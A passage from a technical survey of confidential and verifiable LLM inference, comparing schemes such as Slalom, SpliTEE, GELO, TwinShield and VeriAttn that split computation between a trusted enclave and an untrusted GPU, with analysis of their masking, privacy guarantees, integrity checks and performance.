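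That 5% is relative to running the network modulo a large prime, which is slower than a normal implementation. Tramèr and Boneh estimated that SafetyNets processed about 13 inputs a second with its speech network on a notebook processor, while their SGX enclave processed over 3,500 a second with the same network. An enclave also simplifies the protocol. It can compute ReLU itself and exchange data with the GPU at every layer, so it needs to check only the linear operations. But the client must trust the enclave's hardware, which SafetyNets doesn't require.

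### Hiding questions with known answers

Soter, a system by Shen and colleagues, protects a vendor's model on a customer's device. The enclave sends the real data to the GPU along with test inputs whose correct outputs it already has. Saini and colleagues describe the same mechanism in *TSQP* (2025), a system for networks with low-precision weights.

If the enclave used the same few test inputs every time, an attacker could learn to recognise them and answer only those correctly. Computing the answer to a new test input each time would be slow. Soter avoids both problems by combining stored answers. Before inference, the enclave creates ten random inputs for each operation it will give the GPU, and computes their outputs. Later, it multiplies some of these inputs by random numbers and adds them up to get a new test input. Combining the corresponding stored outputs in the same way, with the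 same numbers, gives the expected answer.

With the weights from the earlier example, suppose the enclave has stored the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) with their outputs, (1, −2) and (2, 1). Twice the first input plus three times the second is (2, 3), so the expected output for (2, 3) is twice (1, −2) plus three times (2, 1), or (8, −1). The enclave gets this answer without multiplying by the weight matrix.

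This rule works only for linear operations. Shen and colleagues also apply it to ReLU, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive number scales its output by the same number. But the ReLU of a sum is not generally the sum of the ReLUs, so the stored answers do not give the right result for ReLU.

The enclave sends a test input each time it hands data to the GPU. It also runs the network's first two operations itself, so that the attacker does not know the real inputs to the operations on the GPU. Shen and colleagues tried 10,000 attacks that randomly changed the weights on the GPU. Soter detected all of them, 99.9% with fewer than ten test inputs, and raised no false alarms. The checks took about a tenth of the total running time in most of the networks they tested.

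*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) applies a similar idea to whole prompts. The user inserts extra tokens at random positions, which a privacy mechanism hides from the provider. The user then compares the model's output for these tokens with stored results.

Known-answer checks give a weaker guarantee than Freivalds' check, which examines every real result. Soter's experiment changed the weights, which affects real and test inputs alike, so it did not cover an attacker who leaves the weights alone and falsifies individual results. If each exchange contains one real input and one test input, such an attacker could change one of the two results at random and escape detection half the time, even if the inputs looked exactly alike. In practice the inputs differ, and Saini and colleagues used the small number of stored inputs to identify the tests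 and bypass the check completely.

### Rounding errors and exact checks

Freivalds' check can require exact equality only if the arithmetic is exact. Floating-point results depend on the order of the additions. In single precision, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001, but subtracting first gives 1. A GPU adds thousands of products in an order that suits its hardware, so its result can differ slightly from the enclave's even when both work correctly. Slalom avoids this problem by using whole-number arithmetic.

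*Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017) draws the numbers in *s* from a normal distribution. With exact arithmetic, a wrong product would then pass the check with probability zero. Floating-point rounding can make the two sides of the comparison differ even when the product is correct, so the check has to accept differences within a threshold.

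Chen and colleagues use this version to check attention, whose exponentials produce fractions that do not fit Slalom's whole-number arithmetic. They set the tolerance by measuring the differences that arise when the GPU computes honestly. The chance of missing an error depends on its size, measured as the length of the error vector in the row of the result where that length is greatest. If this length is ten times the tolerance, their formula gives at most about an 8% chance that a single check misses the error, and three independent checks reduce this to about one in 2,000. If the length equals the tolerance, the bound for a single check is 68%.

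The tolerance must also suit the number format. *Kernel Contracts* tested its checks in single precision, but notes that companies train large language models in BF16, a two-byte format that keeps far fewer digits and so produces larger rounding errors.

Chen and colleagues argue that small errors are acceptable because language models often tolerate low-precision arithmetic. This is reasonable for accidental rounding errors, which tend to partly cancel out, but an attacker could choose errors within the tolerance that all push the answer in the same direction.

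## Offloading only the weight layers of a language model

Masking and correction work for any product with a fixed weight matrix, and such products make up most of the computation in a language model. Almost all current language models are transformers. They represent each token as a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of blocks with the same structure. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 28 blocks and uses lists of 3,072 numbers. In SpliTEE, Batan Arachchige and colleagues divide its work between a TDX virtual machine and an ordinary GPU as follows:

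| Operation | What it does | Product with fixed weights? | Runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Rescales each token's list to a standard length | No | TEE |
| Query, key and value projections (Q, K, V) | Multiply each list by three weight matrices | Yes | GPU |
| Attention | Compares queries with keys, turns the scores into shares with the softmax function and averages the values accordingly | No | TEE |
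| Output projection | Multiplies the averages by a weight matrix | Yes | GPU |
| Second normalization | Rescales each list again | No | TEE |
| Gate and up projections | Expand each list to 8,192 numbers in two different ways | Yes | GPU |
| Activation function | Applies the non-linear function SiLU to the gate's output and multiplies it by the up projection's output | No | TEE |
| Down projection | Shrinks each list back to 3,072 numbers | Yes | TEE |
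| Language head (once, after the last block) | Scores each of 128,256 possible next tokens | Yes | GPU |

Attention multiplies activations by other activations, so the TEE has no fixed matrix for which to prepare a correction. This matters little for short texts. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, count about 202 million multiplications by weights per token in each block of Llama 2 7B. Attention's own products add 8,192 multiplications for each token of text so far, or about 2% of the total at 500 tokens.

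The down projection is the only product in the table that has fixed weights but stays in the TEE. SpliTEE keeps it there because of the kind of mask SpliTEE uses.

### Gaussian noise instead of a one-time pad

Slalom's masks require whole-number arithmetic. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues adapted them to language models, the rounding changed every answer. SpliTEE uses floating-point arithmetic instead. The TEE draws each mask from a Gaussian distribution, and the rest of the procedure is unchanged.

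Such a mask never hides an activation completely, but a larger one hides it better, and differential privacy gives a way to choose its size. Researchers developed differential privacy for publishing statistics about a group without revealing any one person's data. SpliTEE uses the version in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019), which describes the protection with a single number, μ. (Batan Arachchige and colleagues write it as ε.) Suppose an attacker sees one number drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and must decide whether the distribution's mean is 0 or μ. A mask satisfies the definition if telling any two possible inputs apart is at least as hard as this.

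A one-time pad corresponds to μ = 0, where the attacker can only guess. Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, 1 as borderline and 3 as basically non-private. In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) calculate how well an attacker can detect one person's record in a dataset at such values. If the attacker accepts a false alarm rate of 1%, μ = 1 allows a detection rate of up to 9.2%, compared with 1% for a one-time pad.

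The protection weakens each time the TEE sends the GPU something derived from the same prompt. The combined μ is the square root of the sum of the squared individual μ values, so 100 tokens masked at μ = 1 give a combined μ of 10. For each block, the TEE also sends three different inputs per token: one for the Q, K and V projections, one for the output projection, and one for the gate and up projections. Over 28 blocks, a 100-token prompt produces 8,400 masked lists, with a combined μ of about 92. Dong and colleagues say that a μ of 6 or above gives almost no guarantee of protection.

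Batan Arachchige and colleagues acknowledge that a complete guarantee would have to count all these lists. They count only one offloaded operation, because a guarantee covering them all would require an overwhelming amount of noise. For the rest, they rely on experiments in which they try to reconstruct prompts. The evidence for SpliTEE's protection is therefore largely empirical, whereas Slalom's proof covers everything the GPU receives.

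The guarantee also assumes noise with infinitely many digits, which no computer can produce. *Are We There Yet?* (Jin, McMurtry and colleagues, 2021) showed that common programs for drawing Gaussian noise, including those in NumPy and PyTorch, can never produce certain floating-point numbers. If an attacker subtracts a guessed value from a noisy one and gets one of these numbers, they can rule the guess out. One remedy, described in *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022), is to draw noise from a discrete distribution and round to a fixed grid. But Jin and colleagues found that the time a discrete sampler takes can reveal the size of the noise. SpliTEE draws its masks in advance, which should make this timing harder to exploit.

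### Large masks and rounding errors

The standard deviation of the noise is the greatest possible distance between two inputs, divided by μ. Normalization limits this distance by rescaling each token's list of numbers to a length of at most √3,072, or about 55, and then multiplying each number by a learned scale. If all the learned scales were 1, two lists could be at most 111 apart. The looser formula that Batan Arachchige and colleagues prove gives 825. At μ = 1, the TEE would then add noise with a standard deviation of 825 to numbers of typical size 1.

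Noise of this size causes rounding errors when the TEE removes it, because single precision keeps only about seven significant digits. If the true output is 1.2345678 and the mask adds 1,000,000, single precision rounds the sum to 1,000,001.25, and subtracting the 1,000,000 leaves 1.25. Batan Arachchige and colleagues prove a bound on this error that grows with the size of the mask. They measured an average error of about 0.0001 at μ = 1, and 0.0015 with the much stronger noise of μ = 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt.

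Artificially enlarging the errors showed how much error a model tolerates. At an average error of 0.001, the answers were 94% similar in meaning to those computed without errors. The similarity fell to 83% at 0.01 and 10% at 0.02.

They also compared the answers with those of the original Llama-3.2-3B, in the same test that they gave Slalom's masks:

| Masks | Identical answers | Matching tokens | Similarity in meaning |
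|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, μ = 1/√*n* | 10% | 42.6% | 95.6% |
| Gaussian, μ = 0.5 | 67% | 85.4% | 99.4% |
| Gaussian, μ = 1 | 84% | 91.5% | 99.7% |
| Gaussian, μ = 5 | 98% | 99.4% | 99.96% |
| Gaussian, μ = 10 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Slalom's, adapted | 0% | 20.2% | 93.1% |

Gaussian masks preserve the text better than the adapted Slalom at every setting, though the advantage shrinks as privacy improves. The comparison may be unfair to Slalom. The adapted version multiplies in single precision on the GPU, while the original needs double precision to keep masked products exact. Unless the adaptation handles large products some other way, part of its error comes from inexact products, which the original design avoids.

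The down projection needs much larger masks than the others. Its input is the product of the gate and up results, so the formula for the greatest distance contains the square of the normalized list's length, multiplied by factors for both weight matrices. With all learned scales equal to 1, the formula gives about 31 million before those factors are applied, compared with 825 for the normalized lists. When Batan Arachchige and colleagues offloaded the down projection with masks of this kind, rounding errors drastically changed the model's output.

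Double precision would make the errors about 500 million times smaller, but the extra storage and time would cancel much of the benefit, so they left the down projection in the TEE. A tighter formula might help. For example, theirs includes a factor of about 90 for multiplying a vector's entries by numbers between 0 and 1, even though this can't increase the vector's length.

### Reconstructing the prompt

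For their reconstruction attack, Batan Arachchige and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-3B on 1,800 texts to recover text from the inputs to the first block's Q, K and V projections. They then tested it on 500 other prompts.

The accuracy of almost 80% without masks measures similarity in meaning. Those reconstructions contained 72% of the original tokens. When GPT-5.4 repaired the garbled wording, the similarity rose to nearly 90%. With masks at μ = 1, the similarity was about 5%, even though the attacker had trained on masked data. From a masked prompt about bee pollen, the attack produced a rambling text about relationships. That text contained 22% of the original tokens, no more than two unrelated prompts typically share.

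The masks still protected against this attack at μ = 1,000, where the similarity was under 7%, but at μ = 2,500 the similarity reached 78%. Batan Arachchige and colleagues take this as evidence that μ = 1 is safe. The evidence would be stronger if their attack made full use of the weights. The input to the first block's Q, K and V projections depends only on the token, so an attacker with the weights can compute it for all 128,256 tokens and find the closest match. Without masks, this should recover practically the whole prompt, whereas their attack recovered 72% of it.

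With all learned scales equal to 1, the noise at μ = 1,000 has a standard deviation of about 0.8. Two unrelated lists are about 78 apart, so the lookup should still work easily at this noise level, where the trained model failed. At μ = 1, the standard deviation is about ten times the distance between the lists, so an attacker learns very little from a single masked list. Setting μ = 1 may therefore be reasonable, but an attacker could try to combine the thousands of masked lists that one prompt produces.

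Other attacks use the weights directly. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) describes one that starts with a guessed input and adjusts it step by step until the model's activations match the observed ones. The attacker doesn't need to know the prompt's subject or length. *Understanding Privacy Leakage from Large Language Models in Split Inference* (2026) reports accurate reconstructions by similar matching, even from activations with added Gaussian noise. In split inference, though, the noise usually stays in the computation, so it has to be small enough for the model to work. SpliTEE removes its noise after each product, so it can use far more noise.

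### Why the gain stays below two

Batan Arachchige and colleagues timed 45 prompts of about 100 tokens each, in batches of 15, with answers of 100 to 800 tokens. Running Llama-3.2-3B entirely in the TDX virtual machine took 14 times as long on average as running it on the unprotected GPU. The same CPU without TDX took 13 times as long, so most of the slowdown comes from using a CPU rather than a GPU. Split execution with masks took 8.4 times as long as the GPU, so it was about 1.7 times as fast as TDX alone. The gain was larger for Qwen3-4B, a slightly bigger model. With 800-token answers, it took almost 83 seconds in TDX and at most 36 seconds with split execution.

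Masking added only 8 to 9% to split execution time, not counting the time to prepare masks and corrections. The adapted Slalom took about 2 seconds longer than SpliTEE for 400 tokens and almost 5 seconds longer for 800. SpliTEE was up to 43% faster. Neither system checked the GPU's results, and both kept the down projection in the TEE. Slalom's masks don't need to grow with the activations, so a version that also offloads the down projection might reduce the difference in speed.

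Under Amdahl's law, if a part that takes a fraction *p* of a task's time becomes *s* times as fast, the whole task becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. The down projections contain about 705 million of Llama-3.2-3B's 3.2 billion weights, or 22%. Suppose that each weight takes the same time to process and that the GPU speeds up everything except the down projections by a factor of 14. Then *p* is 0.78 and the whole computation becomes 3.6 times as fast. With an infinitely fast GPU, it would become about 4.5 times as fast.

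The measured gain of 1.7 is less than half of 3.6, so the down projection explains only part of the remaining time. If the unprotected GPU takes one unit of time to run the whole model, split execution takes 8.4 units. The down projections take about 3 of these by this estimate, the GPU's products less than 1, and masking about 0.6. About 4 units remain for attention, the other operations in the TEE, and moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU. Batan Arachchige and colleagues say that the operations left in the TEE have little effect on the total, which suggests that most of this time goes to moving data. Generating one token takes at least 85 exchanges with the GPU, three for each block and one for the language head. A faster GPU would barely help, because removing the GPU's share of the time would raise the gain to at most 1.9.

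### Mixing tokens together

GELO hides activations without adding masks. Belikov and Fedotov designed it for data centres that have a few confidential GPUs and many ordinary ones, so their trusted side is itself a GPU. It handles a batch of tokens together as a matrix *H*, with one row per token:

1. The trusted side draws a secret invertible matrix *A* and computes *AH*. Each row of the result is a mixture of all the tokens in the batch.
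2. The untrusted GPU multiplies the mixtures by the weights and returns *AHW*.
3. The trusted side multiplies the result by the inverse of *A*, which leaves *HW*.

The earlier example used the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3). With the same weights, if the rows of *A* are (1, 1) and (1, 2), the GPU receives (3, 4) and (4, 7) and returns (11, −2) and (18, −1). Twice the first result minus the second is (4, −3), and the second minus the first is (7, 1), which are the correct outputs for the two inputs.

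GELO needs no stored corrections, and the mixing causes little rounding error. When Llama 2 7B ran in the two-byte BF16 format, its most likely next token was the same with and without GELO 98.8% of the time. But the method needs large batches, because a single token has nothing to mix with.

GELO's reported overhead of 20 to 30% is relative to sending unprotected data to a second GPU, for batches of 64 to 1,024 tokens. Copying data takes most of the time in both cases. With 512 tokens, generating *A*, mixing and unmixing took 2.8 milliseconds, while the offloaded product took 0.44 milliseconds. A trusted GPU of the same speed would have finished sooner by computing the product without offloading it, even if the Q, K and V projections shared one *A*.

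In a fuller prototype, three extra GPUs computed the Q, K and V projections for a 7-billion-parameter model. The prototype processed 669 tokens a second, compared with 3,679 on the trusted GPU alone. Belikov and Fedotov attribute the slowdown to unoptimized communication, but Amdahl's law also limits what better engineering could achieve. By their count, these projections make up about a quarter of the multiplications in a block, so offloading only them could make the model at most about 1.3 times as fast.

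Belikov and Fedotov offer no cryptographic proof. They argue that many combinations of *A* and *H* give the same mixture, and that drawing a new *A* for each batch prevents an attacker from combining batches. The simplest choice is an orthogonal *A*, which is easy to invert but reveals how the numbers in the tokens' lists vary together. When this was the only protection, standard methods for separating mixed signals recovered some tokens almost exactly. Adding 5% random rows, with ten times the magnitude of the real ones, largely stopped these attacks. A trained model could still often detect which texts were in a batch, but it failed to recover individual tokens when the batch mixed many texts and the random rows were large.

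These attacks all try to undo the mixture, but an attacker could instead test guesses at the prompt. Every original row is a weighted sum of the rows that the GPU receives, whatever *A* is. If the batch has 512 rows of 4,096 numbers each, a row computed from a wrong guess will almost never be such a sum. Someone with the public weights could therefore guess one token at a time, compute the activations for each candidate and keep those that pass the test. The random rows would not prevent this, because the original rows would still be such sums. Computing the first few layers on the trusted side, as GELO does, would not prevent it either, because the attacker can compute those layers for each guess. Rounding would make the test less exact, and Belikov and Fedotov do not report trying this attack.

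## Attention multiplies two secrets

The TEE cannot prepare corrections for attention as it does for weight layers, because attention has no fixed matrix. A transformer divides attention among several heads, which each work on their own part of every token's list. Each head computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*) *V*

Each token's query is a row of *Q*, its key is a row of *K*, and its value is a row of *V*. Each query has *d* entries. The model computes all three matrices by multiplying the tokens' activations by weights, so they depend on the user's prompt.

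The product *QK*ᵀ, where ᵀ means that the rows of *K* become columns, contains a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the row's total, which turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. Multiplying the weights by *V* gives each token a weighted average of the values. In models that generate text, a token uses only the scores for itself and earlier tokens.

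### The cross terms

Suppose the TEE adds a secret mask *R* to *Q* and another, *S*, to *K*. The GPU multiplies the two masked matrices and returns

(*Q* + *R*)(*K* + *S*)ᵀ = *QK*ᵀ + *QS*ᵀ + *RK*ᵀ + *RS*ᵀ

The TEE needs only the first term, *QK*ᵀ. It can compute the last term, *RS*ᵀ, offline because that term contains only masks. The two cross terms, *QS*ᵀ and *RK*ᵀ, contain the user's data, so the TEE has to compute them online. Each takes exactly as many multiplications as *QK*ᵀ, so the TEE would do twice as many multiplications online as it would by computing *QK*ᵀ directly.

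If one token has the query (2, 1) and another has the key (1, 3), their score modulo 11 is 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. With the masks (5, 9) and (4, 7), the GPU receives (7, 10) and (5, 10) and returns 7 × 5 + 10 × 10 = 135, which is 3 modulo 11. The TEE has already multiplied the two masks and got 83, or 6. Subtracting this leaves −3, or 8, because the GPU's result also includes two cross terms. These are the query times the second mask, which is 15, or 4, and the first mask times the key, which is 32, or 10. Subtracting them too gives −17, or 5, which is the correct score. However, the TEE needs four multiplications to compute the cross terms, while computing the score directly takes only two.

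Masking only the queries would remove one cross term, but the other would still take as much computation as the original product, and the GPU would receive the real keys. The product of the shares and *V* has the same problem.

Softmax is another obstacle, because a mask added to the scores before softmax cannot be removed afterwards. The scores 1 and 2 give shares of about 27% and 73%. If the TEE adds 3 to the first score, the shares become about 88% and 12%. The size of the change depends on the real scores, so the TEE cannot prepare a correction in advance. Adding the same number to every score in a row leaves the shares unchanged, but the GPU can then see the differences between the scores.

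### Billions of scores

The simplest split sends the two products to the GPU and keeps softmax in the TEE. The scores then have to travel to the TEE and the shares back to the GPU. For LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, the traffic in one direction works out as follows:

| Prompt | Scores per layer (tokens² × 32 heads) | Size per layer at two bytes each | All 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
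| 100 tokens | 320,000 | 0.64 MB | 20 MB |
| 1,000 tokens | 32 million | 64 MB | 2 GB |
| 6,000 tokens | 1.15 billion | 2.3 GB | 74 GB |

For comparison, the masked activations for a weight layer with 4,096 inputs take up 49 MB for 6,000 tokens. Leaving out the scores for later tokens, which the model doesn't use, would roughly halve the figures in the table, but they would still grow with the square of the prompt's length.

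The connection is also slower than usual, because a confidential virtual machine must first copy data from its private memory to an area it shares with outside devices. An ordinary program can let the GPU read its memory directly. On the TDX machine that Chen and colleagues used, a single thread copied up to 32 GB a second into shared memory, and the link to the GPU carried about 15 GB a second. Sending 74 GB over that link takes about five seconds, not counting the return trip.

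### The growing cache

Processing the whole prompt at once, as in this calculation, is called prefill. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, which is called decoding. Each new token's query needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so the model stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them.

In LLaMA-7B, each token adds 4,096 numbers for its keys and 4,096 for its values to the cache in every layer. At two bytes each, that is about 524 KB per token over all layers, or 5.2 GB for 10,000 tokens. In many newer models, several heads share keys and values, which makes the cache several times smaller, but a server may hold caches for many users at once.

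If the TEE holds the cache, it must send 5.2 GB to the GPU for every new token, which takes about a third of a second. A modern server processor can read up to 500 GB a second from its own memory, according to Chen and colleagues, so it could read the same cache in about 10 milliseconds. Decoding does very little arithmetic for each number it reads, so the GPU's computing power cannot make up for the transfer time. Keeping the cache in the GPU's memory avoids the transfer but exposes the keys and values unless something hides them.

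### Leaving attention in the TEE

Many designs, including SpliTEE, offload only the weight layers and compute attention in the TEE. This preserves whatever secrecy their masks provide, but it limits the speed on long texts. Attention accounts for a small share of the multiplications on short texts, but Belikov and Fedotov calculate that its share in Llama 2 7B averages about 11% over a 6,000-token prompt. At that share, even an infinitely fast GPU could make the model only about nine times as fast, not counting the time for softmax.

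Softmax takes longer than its small number of operations suggests, because exponentials are slow to compute. In *Securing Transformer-based AI Execution via Unified TEE and Crypto-protected Accelerators*, Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) offloaded the weight layers of four transformers from an SGX enclave. Offloading these layers alone made the models only about 1.5 times as fast. Attention's matrix products then took about 55% of the enclave's time, and softmax took about 35%.

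### TwinShield

Xue and colleagues therefore designed TwinShield, which sends attention's products and exponentials to the GPU as well. It gets the GPU to compute the cross terms too. To do this, the GPU needs the masks, so the enclave disguises them:

1. The enclave draws the masks *R* and *S* and two secret numbers, *a* and *b*.
2. It stacks *Q* + *R* on top of *aR*, and *K* + *S* on top of *bS*. It then shuffles the rows of each stack in a secret order.
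3. The GPU multiplies the two stacks. This takes four times as many multiplications as *QK*ᵀ.
4. The enclave undoes the shuffling and divides by *a*, *b* or *ab* where necessary. It now has (*Q* + *R*)(*K* + *S*)ᵀ, (*Q* + *R*)*S*ᵀ, *R*(*K* + *S*)ᵀ and *RS*ᵀ. The first minus the second and third, plus the fourth, is *QK*ᵀ.

In the example with the score of 5, these four products are 3, 10, 5 and 6. Combining them gives 3 − 10 − 5 + 6 = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The enclave's work grows only with the number of entries in the matrices it sends and receives.

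For softmax, TwinShield uses the rule that *e*ˣ⁻ʳ × *e*ʳ = *e*ˣ. The enclave subtracts a mask *r* from each score *x*, and the GPU returns the exponential of the difference. The enclave multiplies this by *e*ʳ, which it prepared offline, and then divides each result by the sum of its row.

Xue and colleagues tested TwinShield on an Intel Xeon Gold 6342 with SGX and an Nvidia A40 GPU. The times for one inference in seconds, including checks of the GPU's results, were:

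| Model | Everything in the enclave | Only weight layers on the GPU | TwinShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (images) | 0.713 | 0.523 | 0.188 |
| BERT (text) | 1.294 | 0.886 | 0.216 |
| CLIP (images and text) | 1.972 | 1.298 | 0.363 |
| LLaMA-7B (text) | 113.4 | 75.28 | 18.60 |

TwinShield moved about 87% of the computation to the GPU. It ran 3.8 to 6.1 times as fast as the enclave alone, and 2.8 to 4.1 times as fast as a split that left attention in the enclave. Some of the gain came because SGX is slow. On the same processor outside an enclave, the speed-up for BERT fell from 6.0 to 3.8. Converting the models to whole numbers, as Slalom does, lowered accuracy by at most 1.9 percentage points.

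These times exclude the offline phase, which is long for softmax because every score needs its own mask and exponential. For 256 tokens, the enclave spent 5.8 milliseconds preparing these masks and exponentials and 1.2 milliseconds on its online work, so the exponentials mostly moved to the offline phase.

The speed-up for BERT grew with the length of the text, from 2.8 times at 64 tokens to 10.7 times at 256, but traffic between the enclave and the GPU would probably limit the speed-up for much longer texts. Eight numbers pass between them for every attention score. The GPU returns four from the first product, the exponential takes one number out and one back, and the enclave sends a masked share and its mask for the product with *V*. At four bytes per number, a 6,000-token prompt in LLaMA-7B would require about 37 GB of traffic per layer.

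TwinShield's privacy is also doubtful. Batan Arachchige and colleagues object that combining scaling and shuffling is ad hoc, open to algebraic attacks and not backed by a security proof. They aim this criticism at the non-linear operations, but TwinShield uses the combination for attention's products. It protects softmax with masks, and both protections have weaknesses.

For the products, Xue and colleagues count the possible orders of the rows and values of the secret number, and estimate the security at 13,471 bits for 128 tokens. Their formula gives about 1,700 bits. That would be enough if an attacker had to guess the whole order at once, but the attacker can test two rows at a time by guessing *a*, dividing the second row by it and subtracting the result from the first. If the guess is right, the mask cancels and leaves a real query, whose entries are all small compared with the prime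 of 16.8 million. A wrong guess leaves random-looking numbers of any size.

With 256 rows and an eight-bit *a*, there are only about 16.7 million combinations, which a GPU can easily try. Using different secret numbers for different rows, which Xue and colleagues suggest as extra protection, would not stop the attack because the attack treats each pair separately. The candidate matrices are also not all equally likely, contrary to what they argue, because real activations are small.

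For softmax, they describe the masked scores as one share of a secret, which would make the mask a one-time pad. A one-time pad needs masks drawn from the whole finite field. With eight fractional bits, a mask can represent a value as large as 65,000, but softmax exponentiates its inputs, and double precision cannot represent anything above about *e*⁷⁰⁹. The masks must therefore come from a much narrower range, which leaks information about the scores.

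TwinShield checks the exponentials using a second rule, that multiplying powers of *e* adds their exponents. The enclave multiplies each score by a small secret whole number, adds up the results and includes the sum among the numbers it sends. The exponential of the sum must equal the product of the individual exponentials, each raised to its secret power. Small powers limit the computation needed for the check, and Xue and colleagues tried upper limits from 2 to 7. But a GPU could double one exponential and halve another, and the check would pass whenever their secret powers are equal, which happens half the time if the powers are 1 or 2.

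### Shuffling that softmax does not affect

Another approach disguises the queries and keys by shuffling their entries in the same way, which leaves the scores unchanged. If the query (2, 1) becomes (1, 2) and the key (1, 3) becomes (3, 1), the score is still 5. In general, if a matrix *P* shuffles the entries within each row, then (*QP*)(*KP*)ᵀ = *QPP*ᵀ*K*ᵀ = *QK*ᵀ, because *P*ᵀ undoes the shuffling. The GPU can compute the scores, softmax and weighted averages without any exchange with the TEE. The values are shuffled too, so the result comes out in shuffled order. The scores are not hidden, so the GPU's owner can see which tokens attend to which.

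KV-Shield uses this method to protect the key-value cache on a user's device. Belikov and Fedotov describe how the TEE shuffles the columns of the attention weights, so the GPU produces a shuffled cache. The TEE restores the order at the end.

In *STIP* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, NDSS 2026), the developer shuffles the rows and columns of every weight matrix, rents a cloud server to run the shuffled model, and gives users only the orders for the first and last layers. Users shuffle their inputs and restore the order of the outputs. The method assumes that the developer and the cloud company do not cooperate, since together they could recover the users' data. It shuffles the entries within each token's vector but keeps the tokens in order, because a model that generates text must know which tokens came earlier.

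Shuffling takes almost no time and does not affect accuracy. STIP ran LLaMA2-7B with a latency of 31.7 milliseconds. Keeping four simple operations in a TEE, to make the model harder to steal, added 9.4% to the latency of a 70-billion-parameter model. Yuan and colleagues ran their own 70-billion-parameter model this way in a commercial service for three months, with 12% more latency. They report no privacy incidents, but a cloud company could have copied data without being detected.

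Belikov and Fedotov point out that both schemes fail when the original weights are public. The server has the shuffled weights, so its owner can compare them with the originals and work out the secret order. Each row has thousands of different numbers, so the match is practically unique.

STIP is meant for proprietary models, but keeping the weights private may not be enough to hide the secret order. Yuan and colleagues describe two of their own services, a campus chatbot and an assistant for cars, for which they fine-tuned open models. Fine-tuning usually changes weights only slightly, so an attacker could probably still match the shuffled rows to those of the open model. Unlike a one-time pad, the secret order also stays the same for many prompts, which gives attackers more data to work with. Yuan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the statistical dependence between the original and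 shuffled data, which is a weaker guarantee than Slalom's.

*Amulet* (2025) goes beyond shuffling and applies secret matrices to both sides of the inputs and weights, mainly to protect the model.

### VeriAttn

Chen and colleagues give up secrecy in their system, VeriAttn (June 2026). The GPU receives the real queries, keys and values, and the TEE only checks its results. This suits a user who already trusts the provider with the prompt but wants proof that it ran the right model correctly.

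The GPU computes the scores, their exponentials and the product of the exponentials with *V*. The TEE checks the exponentials with the same rule as TwinShield, but calculates the expected sum itself, without computing the individual scores. It checks the product with the Gaussian version of Freivalds' check. It then adds up each row of exponentials and divides by the total.

Suppose a query of (2, 1) meets the keys (1, 3) and (0, 1). Leaving out the division by √*d*, the scores are 5 and 1. The TEE has drawn the secret whole numbers 2 and 3. It adds twice the first key to three times the second, which gives (2, 9), and takes the dot product with the query to get 13. The GPU returns *e*⁵ and *e*¹. The TEE squares the first, cubes the second, and takes the logarithm of their product, which is 10 + 3 = 13. If the GPU had used 4 as the first score, the logarithm would have been 11 instead of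 13.

The TEE keeps a running total of the multiplied keys and adds one key for each new row. For a 6,000-token prompt, one check then takes 6,000 logarithms per head instead of up to 36 million exponentials. As with the Gaussian check, the TEE accepts small rounding differences. Raising one exponential and lowering another still works when the secret numbers happen to match, but Chen and colleagues include this case in their error bound. They draw the numbers from a range of adjustable size and repeat the check with new ones.

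On Qwen3-14B with a 6,000-token prompt, checking the exponentials took 0.12 seconds, while computing them in the TEE took 2.34 seconds. Checking the product with *V* took 0.036 seconds, compared with 0.41 seconds to compute it there. Chen and colleagues tested the checks by randomly changing some of the GPU's results by 1% or 0.01, whichever was larger. The checks caught all 1,000 altered runs of each kind and rejected none of the unaltered ones. An attacker would choose changes more carefully, so the error bound is better evidence than this test of how well the checks resist deliberate tampering.

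#### Overlapping the work

The exponentials still have to reach the TEE, and there are as many of them as scores. VeriAttn avoids the return transfer and hides part of the remaining delay with a pipeline. For long prompts, it divides the heads into eight blocks and the exponentials of each block into 32 groups of rows. While the GPU computes one group, the previous group is sent to the TEE, and the TEE checks an earlier one. Short prompts run best with fewer, larger pieces.

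During decoding, the TEE holds the complete key-value cache, and the GPU keeps as much of it as its memory allows. The GPU computes attention over the entries it holds and some others that the TEE sends it, while the TEE processes the rest. Attention divides a sum of weighted values by a sum of exponentials, both taken over tokens, so the TEE combines the two partial results by adding the corresponding sums and then dividing. When the GPU held none of the cache at the start, sending it 40 to 60% of the cache usually worked best and was up to 1.7 times as fast as sending everything.

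#### Results

Chen and colleagues tested four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters in a TDX virtual machine with an Nvidia H20 GPU. They compared VeriAttn with running the whole model in the TEE and with plain splitting, where the GPU does the multiplications and the TEE does softmax and waits for each result. The figures show how many times as fast VeriAttn was:

| Test | Compared with plain splitting | Compared with the TEE alone |
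|---|---|---|
| Prefill, 6,000-token prompt | 2.60 to 3.38 | 3.14 to 5.19 |
| Decoding, 10,000-token answer | 3.86 to 5.42 | 2.21 to 3.15 |

In decoding, plain splitting was slower than using the TEE alone for every model, since the smallest gain over plain splitting is larger than the biggest gain over the TEE alone. Plain splitting also slowed attention during prefill, but it made prefill faster overall because it saved more time on the weight layers than it lost on attention.

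The decoding test favours VeriAttn. Chen and colleagues limited the GPU's part of the cache to 2,000 tokens, although the H20 has 96 GB of memory and could have held the entire cache for the single request they timed. The limit is realistic for a busy server whose memory is full of other users' caches. With a single user, plain splitting would not need to resend old keys and values for each token, so VeriAttn's advantage would probably be smaller.

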